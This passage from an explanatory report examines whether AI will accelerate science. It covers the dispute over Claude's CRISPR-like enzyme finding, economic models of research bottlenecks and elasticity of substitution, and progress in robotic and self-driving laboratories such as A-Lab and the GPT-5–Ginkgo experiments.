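In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a molecular system in viruses that might offer a new way to edit genes. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves, worked for 21 hours, picking out 3,500 enzymes and narrowing them down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, according to Scripps News'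 *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The pattern resembles the one in bacteria that led to CRISPR gene editing.

Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction, but NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that they also ran the laboratory experiments. They haven't yet worked out what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and they haven't published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called it "genuinely intriguing", while other scientists called it early and incremental.

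Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers Claude's key contribution to be spotting the RNA molecules and protein that accompany the enzyme, while Mestre says his group did that more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on those results. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

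Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's work reached Claude through training. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his group found the RNA molecules in data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic says its agents found the same data for themselves. Two teams searching that data for unusual enzymes could easily notice the same pattern independently.

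How much credit Claude deserves depends on which explanation is right. If it found the pattern independently, it did in less than a day something that specialists considered worth years of study, which is no less impressive because they found it first. If it had absorbed Mestre's drafts, it did something closer to looking up the answer. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the finding alone. They would need to know what was in the training data and exactly what instructions the agents received, and Anthropic's report didn't give the precise prompts. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to present the result as Claude's own.

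In Penadés's case, an AI also reached a conclusion that a group had worked out but not published. He too was suspicious at first, and emailed Google because he thought his computer might have been compromised. In both cases, comparing the AI's hours with the scientists' years is unfair to the scientists, because those years included much more than coming up with the idea, including, in Penadés's case, proving it.

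### More papers and more progress

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that science might not advance any faster even if laboratories could test every idea. Scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but progress "by any available measure" stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox and think AI will probably make it worse, though perhaps not in every field.

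They blame the way science works more than any shortage of ideas. Universities reward researchers for publishing a lot, so a tool that makes papers easier to write will lead to more papers, whether or not anyone learns much from them. Scientists can only read so much, and an important result is easier to miss among a thousand routine ones. A summary of the essay, *How AI could slow scientific progress*, adds that a field can become attached to a flawed theory. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the movements of the planets quite well while believing that everything circled the Earth. An AI that made their predictions more accurate might have given them even less reason to question that belief.

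The best reply is that progress might have slowed much more without all that extra effort. If discoveries get harder as scientists use up the easy ones, it takes more and more research just to keep progress constant, so science needs a large increase in research effort. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument in *A golden age of science is coming*, on his blog Noahpinion. He cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the average ability of American researchers fell by between 37% and 53% as science expanded and drew in less able people. He argues that AI could remove this limit on the supply of able researchers, because companies can add capable AI researchers simply by building more chips and data centres.

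This reply explains persuasively why progress slowed, but it doesn't address the shortage of attention. A million able AI researchers would produce a great many papers, and someone would have to work out which mattered. AI could do much of that reading, and Google DeepMind recommends letting peer reviewers use it. But reviewers can't tell from a well-written paper whether its claims are true. Fluent writing used to be at least a weak sign that the author had taken care, but AI has made that sign nearly useless. So for many claims the surest check is still to repeat the experiment, which takes laboratory time.

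### How long the bottleneck might last

Codreanu and colleagues' survey covers two years in which AI became much better at cognitive labour while most laboratories changed little. Even someone who thought robots would take over all experiments by 2040 would expect the bottleneck to move towards the laboratory in those years, so the survey can't show whether this limit is permanent or temporary.

Laboratory bottlenecks have disappeared before. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, mainly because engineers invented far better machines. Companies are now trying to speed up other experiments too. Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup called Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the system's six parts. Much of the speed came from building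 its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Blekhman rightly presents this as evidence that AI alone won't speed up science, but Capable also shows that a determined company can cut much of the waiting.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, expects automation to remove the rest of the bottleneck. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026), he predicts that humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue "in the coming years", and that laboratories will run around the clock. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automation is for now mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Codreanu expects people to remain necessary for validation "at least in the short and medium term", which leaves the long term open. A backlog that kept growing even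 after laboratories had bought the machines to clear it would be better evidence of a permanent limit, but hardly any laboratory has bought those machines yet.

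## How much does progress speed up if only the thinking is automated?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a first estimate of how much faster research would go if AI took over all the thinking while laboratories stayed as they are. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from speeding up one part of a program is limited by that part's share of the running time. If work that took a share p of the time becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times faster. In the invented drug project described earlier, thinking took five of the thirteen years, so p was 5/13 and instant thinking made the project about 1.6 times faster.

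In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, applies the law to whole fields. He sorts the things that slow research down into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure, and verification. AI mostly helps with the first two. He guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up at most. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Aircraft makers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up new production lines, and airlines would have to retrain pilots and replace expensive fleets.

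Duraisamy's percentages are illustrative, and an error in them would change the limit on the speedup much more in mathematics than in aviation. If AI could address 95% of the work in mathematics, the limit would double from 10 times to 20. If it could address 40% of the work in aviation, the limit would rise only from 1.4 times to 1.7.

Amdahl's law also treats the remaining work as fixed, but often it isn't. An AI that chose experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds would make the drug project 2.4 times faster instead of 1.6. Duraisamy accepts that the proportions could change as AI improves, though he still rules out a tenfold speed-up in aviation.

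### How far thinking can stand in for experiments

When thinking becomes cheaper relative to experiments, a sensible research team does more thinking per experiment. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how readily the team can substitute thinking for experiments. If thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments and the team responds by using about 5% more thinking per experiment, σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

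Economists usually put this number into a *production function with constant elasticity of substitution*, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. With T for thinking, E for experiments and everything else, and Y for research output, the formula is:

Yʳ = aTʳ + bEʳ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The numbers a and b reflect how important each input is. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so Tʳ shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes more plentiful. With unlimited thinking, Yʳ = bEʳ, so output is still finite and depends only on the experiments.

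To see how big the gain is, suppose that thinking used to account for a share s of the team's costs. If the team divides its money between the two inputs as well as it can, the other share, 1 − s, equals bEʳ/Yʳ. Removing the thinking term therefore multiplies Yʳ by 1 − s, and taking the r-th root gives the gain in output:

gain = 1/(1 − s), raised to the power σ/(1 − σ)

If a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on thinking, 1/(1 − s) is 2.5. Unlimited thinking then multiplies its output by about 1.4 if σ is 0.25, by 2.5 if σ is 0.5, and by 39 if σ is 0.8. So two people could agree about the laboratory's accounts and still disagree about whether superhuman AI would raise its output by 40% or almost fortyfold.

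At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with cost shares instead of time shares.

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. The formula becomes Y = Tˢ × E¹⁻ˢ (times a constant), so each doubling of thinking multiplies this laboratory's output by about 1.5, however much thinking it already has. When σ is above 1, enough thinking could replace the experiments altogether. Growth can still be slow without a ceiling. At σ = 1, a thousand times as much thinking yields only 63 times as much research. Where there is a high ceiling, it can take a great deal of thinking to approach it. At σ = 0.8, the same thousandfold increase multiplies output by about 15, well short of the ceiling of 39.

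### Bottlenecks in the production of ideas

In most theories of long-run growth, living standards rise because researchers produce new ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, divides that research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. It combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. This creates bottlenecks, because plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

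When machines take over another task, researchers can concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up. But if machines stop at 90% of the tasks, progress eventually depends on how many people are available for the other 10%, however good the machines become. If automation keeps spreading to new tasks, growth can stay steady or rise. It can become explosive if machines take over every task in both research and production.

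The theory draws on an older idea, William Baumol's "cost disease". Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in 1826, while a factory worker now produces vastly more, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve. If thinking became nearly free, laboratory tests could likewise take up more and more of the research budget and increasingly limit how fast research progresses.

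This would help explain why growth in American income per person stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and semiconductors transformed daily life and many inventions made researchers more productive. Charles Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might do the same. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

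### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to quantify the theory. It treats production as a long list of essential tasks. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A machine can fully replace a person at a particular task, but extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another.

To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, Jones and Tonetti then asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". Combining it with official productivity statistics, they conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points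 a year faster than people did at theirs. These improvements raised productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) mainly because firms kept automating more tasks. If firms had stopped doing so in 1950, at least 87% of the later productivity growth would have disappeared.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, which include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also cite computers' share of national income, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though firms now have far more computing power. With an elasticity above 1, the share should have risen.

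The choice of 0.3 for the elasticity matters a great deal when the formula above is applied to extreme cases. Charles Jones's estimate that infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer holds at an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.3 the gain is under 1%, and even at 0.75 it is only about 6%. If AI did all cognitive labour, assumed to be a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 19% at 0.3, rise by 50% at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

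In the published version of his essay, Charles Jones again arrives at a 19% gain in output, according to Conversable Economist, but this time AI replaces half of all inputs to the economy instead of a third. The formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2, the value the blog Bayesian Investor attributes to his recent work. So he has raised the share of the economy that AI can take over and made the bottlenecks more severe, and the two changes cancel out. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all inputs would double output.

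These gains are one-off and leave out the possibility that AI produces ideas that lead to further automation. To include it, Jones and Tonetti simulate the economy year by year. In their model, firms automate a task when it is profitable, the extra output funds more research, and the research improves the machines, which makes more tasks worth automating.

They run two main versions:

| | Machines improve as they have across private business | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
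|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

(An infinite income really means that the model has stopped describing anything that could happen.)

These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked "preliminary", and Jones and Tonetti have revised them several times. An earlier draft put the 2060 gain in the slow version at 19%, and the matching figure on Charles Jones's slides from May seems to be 15%. Growth in the fast version has been revised upward and now reaches 13% a year by 2040. The talk summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation, compared with 87% in the March draft, though the two may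 not measure quite the same thing. Despite the revisions, growth still accelerates slowly in one version and explodes within a few decades in the other.

A more serious reason to distrust the details is that the simulations depend on the gap between machines and people, and that gap depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks farmers and car makers had automated in 1957. Jones and Tonetti report that if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

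Jones and Tonetti also vary how many tasks people must always do, and suggest candidates such as looking after someone with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. If people always do 5% of tasks, machines become infinitely good at the rest and the elasticity is 0.3, the economy becomes about 3.6 times as big. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at their 5%. In the slow version, though, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so someone planning for 2060 wouldn't need to know whether human work will ever become redundant.

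In the model, the work that people still have to do slows growth, whether it involves rewiring a house or negotiating a business deal. Physical work is not a special obstacle, because a robot counts as a machine like any other. Some versions of the model assume that some tasks will stay with people, and others don't, so the model doesn't show whether any will. Restrepo's model takes up that question directly.

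It also assumes that research and the rest of the economy are automated together, because researchers in the model buy the same mix of goods as everyone else. If AI can take over research long before jobs such as plumbing, the model will underestimate how soon new ideas will start to come faster. It may also miss some of the benefits, because its measure of success is economic output. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay notes in his account of it that gains in health could matter more to people than gains in growth.

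### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research alone. It examines how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress, depending on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Its main examples use the equivalent of σ = 0.5.

Labour accounts for about two thirds of spending on research and development, and machines, materials and buildings for the other third. If that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times faster. The formula used earlier gives only 1.5. The figure is higher here because Benjamin Jones's laboratory no longer has to pay for that third and spends the money on its remaining tasks. Those tasks get 1.5 times as much funding as before, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI performs only half of the machine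 tasks, and microscopes and particle accelerators stay as they are, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

The speed-up is much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of today's human research tasks makes progress four times faster, and automating 90% makes it 225 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires automating about half of those tasks, even if the machines are infinitely capable. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it needs to be. If it takes over 60% of the human tasks, machines must become about 100 times more productive to reach a tenfold speed-up, but at 80%, 10 times is enough.

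Benjamin Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and finds that even millions of AI geniuses won't produce a tenfold acceleration if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. Amodei expects roughly a tenfold acceleration in biology, so on this model he must believe either that biologists spend less than half their effort at the bench, or that thinking can replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. His argument that most progress comes from a few brilliant discoveries in effect supports the second.

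Even these ceilings are too high if AI automates only the thinking, because they are based on the assumption that laboratory instruments also become infinitely productive. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget each on thinking, people doing bench work, and equipment and materials. If AI makes the thinking free and nothing else changes, the same method gives a speed-up of 2.25. If the equipment also becomes infinitely productive, the speed-up is 9.

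The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 in research comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which examined how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In every field, weaker members held the team back more than a simple average would suggest, and the typical elasticity was about 0.5. The study uses real data on research, which Jones and Tonetti lack. But it measures how far a good collaborator can make up for a poor one, and brilliant thinking may be better or worse at making up for a shortage of physical inputs such as lab mice.

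Benjamin Jones gives two reasons why faster research might add less to economic growth than his figures suggest. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances, so the initial acceleration partly fades. Growth also depends on progress in many areas at once, so slow areas will hold it back even if others advance quickly. He calls this a "double bottleneck".

He also thinks people set the bar too high by asking about tenfold accelerations. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

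### Computing power in AI research

AI research also depends on experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so a company with millions of automated researchers might still have to wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on researchers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, in two ways. One estimate was well above 1, which would mean enough researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The other was close to zero, which would mean extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

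The two estimates define inputs differently. The first uses raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies bought vastly more of it for each researcher, as firms do when one input can easily replace another.

The second counts experiments at the scale of the most advanced models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. If researchers could easily replace experiments, the companies should have run fewer full-scale experiments per researcher. They didn't, which suggests that they needed both researchers and experiments.

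Which estimate is closer to the truth depends largely on whether techniques that work on small models usually work on large ones. If they do, researchers can learn a lot with few chips, which favours the first estimate. The second is closer if many techniques help only at full scale. Ten years of data from four companies can't settle this, particularly as outsiders have to estimate much of what the companies spend.

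### Is the past a good guide to AI?

Critics of these models object that the elasticities come from a period when technology changed slowly. Coey, writing about an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's work, doubts that the numbers describing how research produces ideas will stay the same once AI does the research. For example, AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better directions. Coey adds that the model can't represent AI improving AI because it treats all ideas alike, so an idea for a better chatbot counts the same as one for a better tractor.

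Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods. A laboratory that gets access to a brilliant AI this year has the same staff, instruments and procedures as last year, but within ten years it could change all of them. But an elasticity that holds when analysis becomes ten times cheaper may not hold when it becomes a million times cheaper. A team could probably find uses for ten times as much analysis of each experiment, but it might run out of things to analyse long before it used a million times as much.

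Economists can reply that computers have already made some research tasks enormously faster. Benjamin Jones estimates that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Commenting on his work, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes something similar in particle physics, where computing has transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work.

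These examples show convincingly that improving one narrow task by a factor of a million isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about AI, because calculators and telescopes never expanded to other tasks. The blogger Bayesian Investor makes this point about Charles Jones's forecasts, arguing that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they would hardly show the effects. The blogger expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario.

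He disagrees with Jones about when robots will match people at general physical work. He expects this by about 2030, while Jones's slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. He doesn't dispute the elasticity, and he thinks Jones's model would give his answer if it used his assumptions. Once robots can do the remaining human tasks, weak links of other kinds, such as energy, will limit growth.

His evidence about robots is much thinner. He relies mainly on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, then claims that the same pattern "generalizes to physical tasks", which is the point in dispute. He also cites robots that have learned some dexterous skills, but doing a few delicate jobs is far short of doing everything a laboratory technician does. Charles Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military research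 agency DARPA held its races for them. Even so, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Working around the scarce input

Jones and Tonetti's model spreads the benefits of new ideas across tasks in a fixed pattern, which Coey thinks is unrealistic. If laboratory tests held back a trillion-dollar industry, inventors would have a strong reason to work on faster tests. The fall in the cost of sequencing a genome shows how much such work can achieve.

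Economists' estimates already reflect some of the effort that goes into relieving bottlenecks. Inventors had an incentive to relieve them throughout the last 150 years, and growth still stayed at about 2%. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory also moves its money to whatever is scarcest. But the historical argument depends on the supply of inventors hardly changing. If AI makes engineers abundant, people could direct far more effort at the bottleneck than ever before, though they would still have to build and test the instruments those engineers design.

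Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate input that companies can multiply by investing in AI. This would remove the main drag on growth in tasks that a digital worker can do, but not in other tasks. He quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", and admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

### Running more experiments

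The formula for unlimited thinking holds the number of experiments fixed, but nothing forces a society to do that. Once thinking is unlimited, research output is proportional to everything else that goes into it. A laboratory system that can run ten times as many experiments, with ten times the staff and equipment, will produce ten times as much research. For the laboratory that used to spend 60% of its budget on thinking, the gains are:

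| Elasticity σ | Experiments stay fixed | Money saved on thinking pays for more experiments | Ten times as many experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 3.4 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 25 times |
| 0.8 | 39 times | 98 times | 390 times |

Even with severe bottlenecks, research could increase tenfold if society builds enough laboratories, and it could probably afford quite a few. Benjamin Jones notes that research and development takes up only about 3% of the economy. Tripling it would therefore cost about another 6% of the economy, which is a large sum but less than many countries spend on health care.

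He assumes that a laboratory can buy whatever it needs at today's prices. That's reasonable for one laboratory but much less so if every laboratory expands at once, because technicians' wages and equipment prices would rise and much of the extra money would go on higher prices for the same inputs. The table also shows gains in the total amount of research, and adding laboratories wouldn't make any single project much faster.

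Money can't quickly produce skilled technicians either. Someone who can reliably keep stem cells alive or operate on a mouse has usually spent years learning how. A tenfold expansion would need about ten times as many of these people, unless machines could do their work.

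## Can robots do the laboratory work?

Robots already do some laboratory work well, mostly repetitive tasks. In an *automated laboratory*, or self-driving laboratory, machines run experiments and software chooses some or all of the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The software represents what is known so far, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiment and take measurements, then the software analyses the results and selects the next experiment.

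The A-Lab at Berkeley, California, works this way on inorganic materials, such as candidates for better batteries. The software proposes a recipe for a compound, and robots mix the powdered ingredients and bake them. An instrument then fires X-rays at the product. Each kind of crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern, so the software can estimate what the powder contains. If it contains too little of the intended compound, the software adjusts the recipe and the robots try again.

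The A-Lab runs overnight with nobody in the room, but it still needs people. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how everything stops and a graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

Engineers rank automated laboratories on a five-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) counts the A-Lab among the few at level four, where design, execution and analysis need minimal human intervention. Even at that level, robot arms often follow fixed movements that require every object to be exactly where the programmer expected, so a missing vial holder or a dropped vial can halt the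 whole experiment. Wu and colleagues built a system designed to let non-experts steer the arm remotely with a 3D mouse and pick up the vial. If that works in practice, one person could look after several laboratories, so automation could eliminate most of the human labour long before it eliminates all of it.

### The A-Lab's corrected results

In 2023 the A-Lab's creators reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. Other chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, argued in 2024 that none of the materials was new. They thought many were known materials in which certain atoms are mixed at random, and that the software had misidentified them as new ones in which the same atoms are ordered.

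In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later accepted part of this. They said that "new" had meant new to the software that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 compounds and found the results for the remaining four inconclusive.

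The robots made 36 intended compounds in under three weeks, which is impressive even if chemists had made some of them before. The main problem was how people and software interpreted the measurements, which is cognitive labour, rather than how the robots handled the powders. More robots wouldn't fix that and could make it worse, because each experiment depends on the last result. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that a single false observation can distort later decisions. False observations have many possible causes in biology. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) mentions contamination, sample mix-ups, gradual drift and failures that trigger no alarm.

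### Repeated tests and one-off experiments

Laboratories have automated repetitive tests for decades. In 1957 a machine called the AutoAnalyzer let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour, according to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026). Today the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Its machines treat and photograph cells in standard plastic plates. This is *fixed automation*, which works because every plate is the same shape and goes through the same steps. A *general-purpose robot* would handle irregular tasks, using the same pipettes and centrifuges that people use.

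The difference matters because someone has to pay to set up each automated test. Suppose the setup takes $50,000 of engineering and saves $100 of labour per run, so the laboratory breaks even after 500 runs. A drug company that runs the test a thousand times a week recovers its money in days, while a student who needs it 12 times saves $1,200 and loses $48,800. If a general-purpose robot could learn the test from a day's instruction costing $600, the break-even point would fall to six runs. Automating the student's experiment would then make sense, provided the robot had enough other work to cover its own cost.

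According to R&D World, Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, divides experiments into rough thirds: work repetitive enough to automate in-house, work best sent to outside contractors, and one-off work that may never be worth automating. He therefore doubts that humans will ever fully leave the laboratory, but this conclusion assumes that setting up a new experiment will stay expensive.

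For now, it is reasonable to assume that robots can't do all laboratory work. *Airalogy* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that writing standard protocols for every niche experiment would be impractical, even just for record-keeping. It gives the example of a laboratory that invented a way to make propeller-shaped gold nanoparticles in 2024, when no standard protocol for the method could have existed. A robot programmer would face the same problem and would also have to get every movement right.

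Michelle Lee, who runs the San Francisco startup Medra, thinks general-purpose robots will make laboratory automation cheaper. She told Nautilus that scientists use 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, but only a few hundred have automated versions. A normal centrifuge costs $2,000 and an automated one $80,000, largely because so few laboratories buy them. A robot that could open the lid of a normal centrifuge and press its buttons would save $78,000 on the centrifuge, and could also use the other instruments.

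### OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

One of the largest recent tests connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The laboratory consists of carts, each with an instrument and a robotic arm, joined by a track that carries plates between them. It is more flexible than fixed automation because Ginkgo can rearrange the carts and program new sequences, but less flexible than a general-purpose robot because every experiment has to fit on a standard plate.

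Smith, Wong and colleagues used an autonomous laboratory driven by GPT-5 to improve cell-free protein synthesis (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). In this technique, scientists make a protein by mixing DNA and other chemicals with the contents of burst bacteria, instead of growing living cells that make it. GPT-5 had to find the cheapest recipe for producing a fluorescent green protein. The laboratory tested 78 recipes on each plate, four times each, and incubated them for about 20 hours. GPT-5 then received the results and designed more plates. The laboratory tested nearly 30,000 recipes in six rounds over six months.

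| Step | GPT-5 and the machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Designed the plates and rejected invalid designs | Set the goal, the available ingredients and the rules for a valid design |
| Running them | Mixed the liquids, moved the plates and incubated them | Wrote the robots' procedures, prepared the bacterial extract, loaded and unloaded supplies |
| Measuring | Measured the glow and calculated how much protein each recipe made | Ran the best recipes by hand in small tubes |
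| Deciding what to change | Interpreted the results and suggested new ingredients | Bought the ingredients, fixed unreliable liquids, improved the DNA and the extract |

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more of it per litre. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set that record, called it "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

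The improvement is real, but GPT-5 and the robots account for only part of it. The record-breaking figures come from reactions that people ran by hand in tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe made only a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Smith and colleagues also based the old record on Jewett's published figures, so they were comparing results from two laboratories.

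Over 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe was bacterial extract and DNA. The new recipes contain less of both, but the standard procedure put the same amounts into every reaction, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen them. On the paper's figures, that change would have cut the cost per gram by about a fifth at the same yield, which is half of the total saving. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because using less extract could easily have reduced the yield. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, better data and a copy of Jewett's paper. People had also just improved the DNA and the extract, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

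Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, one because of a unit conversion error. But the laboratory work needed a lot of practical help from people. In the first round, identical mixtures gave very different results, a problem GPT-5 recorded in its notebook entries. Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. This was much more than providing the right questions and constraints, which Ginkgo's founders told NPR people must still do, in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

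### Newer companies and self-building laboratories

Medra's claims are harder to assess. Lee says its AI has learned to operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists use every day, according to El Español's *Medra lleva robots e inteligencia artificial al laboratorio para acelerar nuevos fármacos* (2026), which also describes a laboratory with hundreds of robots. But operating an instrument in a demonstration is much easier than operating it reliably for months, and Medra gave no success rates when it announced a project with the military agency DARPA in June 2026. Developing a new test often takes months of refinement before anyone can run it at scale, according to the same announcement, and Medra hopes to automate that work too.

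Lila Sciences has raised $235 million to build "AI Science Factories". It claims to have developed an experimental cancer treatment, which engineers immune cells inside the patient's body, for about 1% of what the leading competitor spent. According to Scientific American, this claim comes from the company's own case study and nobody has independently confirmed it. Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, believes a shortage of intelligence holds back most Nobel-level discoveries, and that running more experiments by brute force yields only a slightly better drug. If he is right, robots matter less to the biggest discoveries than Medra supposes.

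Periodic Labs, which also plans to have AI learn from its own automated laboratories, launched in September 2025 with $300 million. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, co-wrote the A-Lab paper. The company hopes to find better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, but it announced no such discovery at launch.

The most relevant work for one-off experiments is a university project, *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tries to automate adapting a laboratory to a new experiment. Its AI agents photograph the room and build a simulation of it. They work out what the robot needs to learn, practise in the simulation and then, with a person's approval, practise on the real equipment.

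In the main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles that glow. It wrote a 236-command program for a liquid-handling machine, which filled a 96-well plate with different mixtures. A robotic arm then moved the plate through 19 stages to seal it and load it into an instrument, which heated the mixtures and measured their light for eight hours. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. Chemists already knew how to make these particles, so the experiment mainly tested the automated laboratory. It shows that AI can do some of the engineering that makes one-off experiments expensive to automate, but it doesn't show how cheaply or how often AI can do it.

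### Skills that people can't explain

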